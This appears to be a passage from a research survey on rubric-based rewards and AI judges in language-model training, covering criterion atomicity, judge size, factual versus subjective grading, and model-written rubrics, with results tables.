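Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, take a position between the two, which they call "maximum viable atomicity". The usual advice is that each criterion should test one thing. They argue that taking this advice literally damages the reward, and that a criterion should test the smallest unit that is meaningful by itself. Splitting criteria further can reward answers that are confidently wrong but share some features with a correct one.

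In this invented example, a hospital trainee asks how to treat a patient who may have had a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug can help, but a brain scan must first rule out bleeding, which the drug could make fatal. One rubric gives one point for recommending the drug and one point for requiring the scan. A second rubric has a single criterion, "recommends the drug only after a scan has ruled out bleeding". The table shows each rubric's scores for a group of four responses and the resulting advantages under standard GRPO.

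| Response | Two criteria: score | Two criteria: advantage | One criterion: score | One criterion: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scan first, then the drug if there is no bleeding | 1.0 | +1.5 | 1 | +1.7 |
| B. Give the drug immediately | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| C. Ask a specialist | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |
| D. Keep the patient under observation | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |

With two criteria, the dangerous answer earns half marks and training makes it more likely, whereas the single criterion makes it less likely. B still scores no lower than C under the single criterion, so an author who considers B the worst answer would also need to add a penalty for it.

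But the single criterion is compound, so a careless judge may award the full mark just because the drug is mentioned. If this happens with probability $q$, response B's average score is $q$, compared with 0.5 when the judge marks two separate criteria correctly. The single criterion is therefore safer only if the judge makes this mistake less than half the time.

Mehta and colleagues look for such mistakes before using a criterion. The criterion's author grades a response by hand and checks that the AI judge agrees. The author then edits the response to change the correct verdict and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. For the stroke criterion, the edit would remove the scan and keep the drug. When the judge and author disagree, the author looks for ambiguity in the wording. For example, one criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation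 until the author defined alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds. Mehta and colleagues also split any criterion that is too broad for the judge to grade reliably.

After training on about 900 prompts with rubrics of this kind, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria on new prompts, up from 57.9%. Its scores on two outside tests of instruction following also rose, by 8.4 and 10.1 points. But the expert criteria for every prompt had gone through the same checks, and no comparison run used criteria split as far as possible. The gains, which come from one training run, therefore support the procedure as a whole, and Mehta and colleagues leave the effect of each design choice to later work.

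### Weaker judges and more precise criteria

In their August 2026 survey, Shan and Shao report that smaller judges may need more precise rubrics, while larger judges can manage with coarser ones. They cite *EvoLM* (2026), in which a model learns to write rubrics that widen the gap between a judge's scores for preferred and rejected responses. During training, the criteria became more precise, growing from an average of 59 characters to 112, while their number stayed at about three or four.

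In the rubric for one mathematics problem, a single criterion carried 80% of the weight and included the expected answer, an area of 144. The judge only had to look for that number instead of following a proof. This makes grading easier for a weak judge, but if the rubric's writer has the answer wrong, the judge will penalize every correct response.

*EvoLM* attributes the improvement to small judges being unreliable at overall judgments, which supports the first half of the survey's claim. Testing the second half requires comparing judges of different sizes. The changes in the rubrics don't allow that comparison, because the judge stayed the same while the rubrics evolved.

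Two other studies do compare judges. Gunjal and colleagues found that reading the criteria helped judges of every size choose the better response, and helped the smallest most. When they used different judges for training, the rubric helped most with a 7-billion-parameter judge, raising the trained model's score by 4.7 points. These judges gave one overall rating with or without the rubric, so the benefit came from reading the criteria, not from marking them one by one. The gap between the best and worst judge hardly narrowed, from 3.4 points without rubrics to 2.9 with them.

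The RAND results on BioTAQ show a similar pattern for separate marking. Separate marking reduced the error of all three smaller judges, by 10.8 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and slightly increased the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models handle many criteria in one prompt poorly, but caution that the differences may be due to chance. On TwistDNA, separate marking increased every judge's error, so a weak judge doesn't always benefit. All five judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may handle long rubrics better.

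### Factual and subjective tasks

AI judges grade some criteria more reliably than others, however finely the rubric divides them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts assessed each of 100 samples of research plans. Individual AI judges agreed with the experts' majority verdict 78% to 84% of the time on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on whether it was clear how to carry it out. On the task-specific criteria, the judges tended to err by withholding credit that the experts gave, probably because the two groups treated partly met criteria differently.

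Yes/no questions seem especially useful for checking facts against a source. *Ask, Don't Judge* breaks each criterion into such questions and reports results at least as good as established methods. Its best results were in judging whether summaries were factually consistent with the original text.

The evidence on essay grading is less clear. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports the highest agreement between AI and human graders on a set of essays that needed one overall score. On another set, where the AI had to score six traits, agreement reached only 0.32 even with the best combination of model and prompt. Trait scores were more accurate on a third set. Because the essays and human graders also differed between sets, these results don't isolate the effect of rubric detail.

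In the same experiments, full guidelines worked better than keywords for an overall score, but keywords usually worked better for scoring several traits, perhaps because six long descriptions are too much for a judge to apply at once. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites a 2026 study of essays and instruction following that fits this explanation. In that study, more complex rubrics lowered agreement with people, while typical examples, extra context and a separate call for each criterion tended to raise it.

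### Rubrics that models write for themselves

The value of extra detail also depends on who writes it. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter judges on pairs of responses in which the worse one had the more attractive style. Each judge used rubrics written by the model it was built from, and most of these rubrics barely changed its confidence in the correct answer.

To find out whether the judges were ignoring the rubrics, the researchers sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them. They kept 300 pairs with at least one good rubric and one poor one.

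| Rubric | Tulu3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The judges clearly followed the rubrics, including the bad ones. But GPT-5 rated each rubric's quality partly on how well it distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, and a developer who didn't already know which response was preferred couldn't select rubrics that way.

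Kawabata and Sugawara then trained one model to write helpful rubrics and another to ignore misleading ones. For Qwen3-8B, this raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 74.7% without rubrics to 78.5%, about the same as using rubrics from a model four times larger (78.4%). For Tulu3-8B, it raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3%, far below the 70.4% achieved with the larger model's rubrics. A stronger model may write better criteria, but its rubric may also reveal which response it favors, because the rubric can depend on the two responses being compared.

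Models can also apply their own criteria consistently and still disagree with people. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, had five models write criteria for four kinds of text and then score texts with them. A model's scores with and without worked examples usually agreed 70% to 90% of the time, and GPT-4o's agreed 92% on biomedical summaries.

When the models used rubrics written by people, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for conversation and general assistance, 0.5 for news summaries and less than 0.3 for biomedical summaries. The 92% and the 0.3 come from different rubrics, so they aren't directly comparable. Poor choice of criteria doesn't seem to be the main problem, because when GPT-4o wrote criteria for the biomedical summaries without seeing examples, every distinct one matched a criterion that people had used. A model can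 know that a summary should be accurate but lack the medical knowledge to check it.
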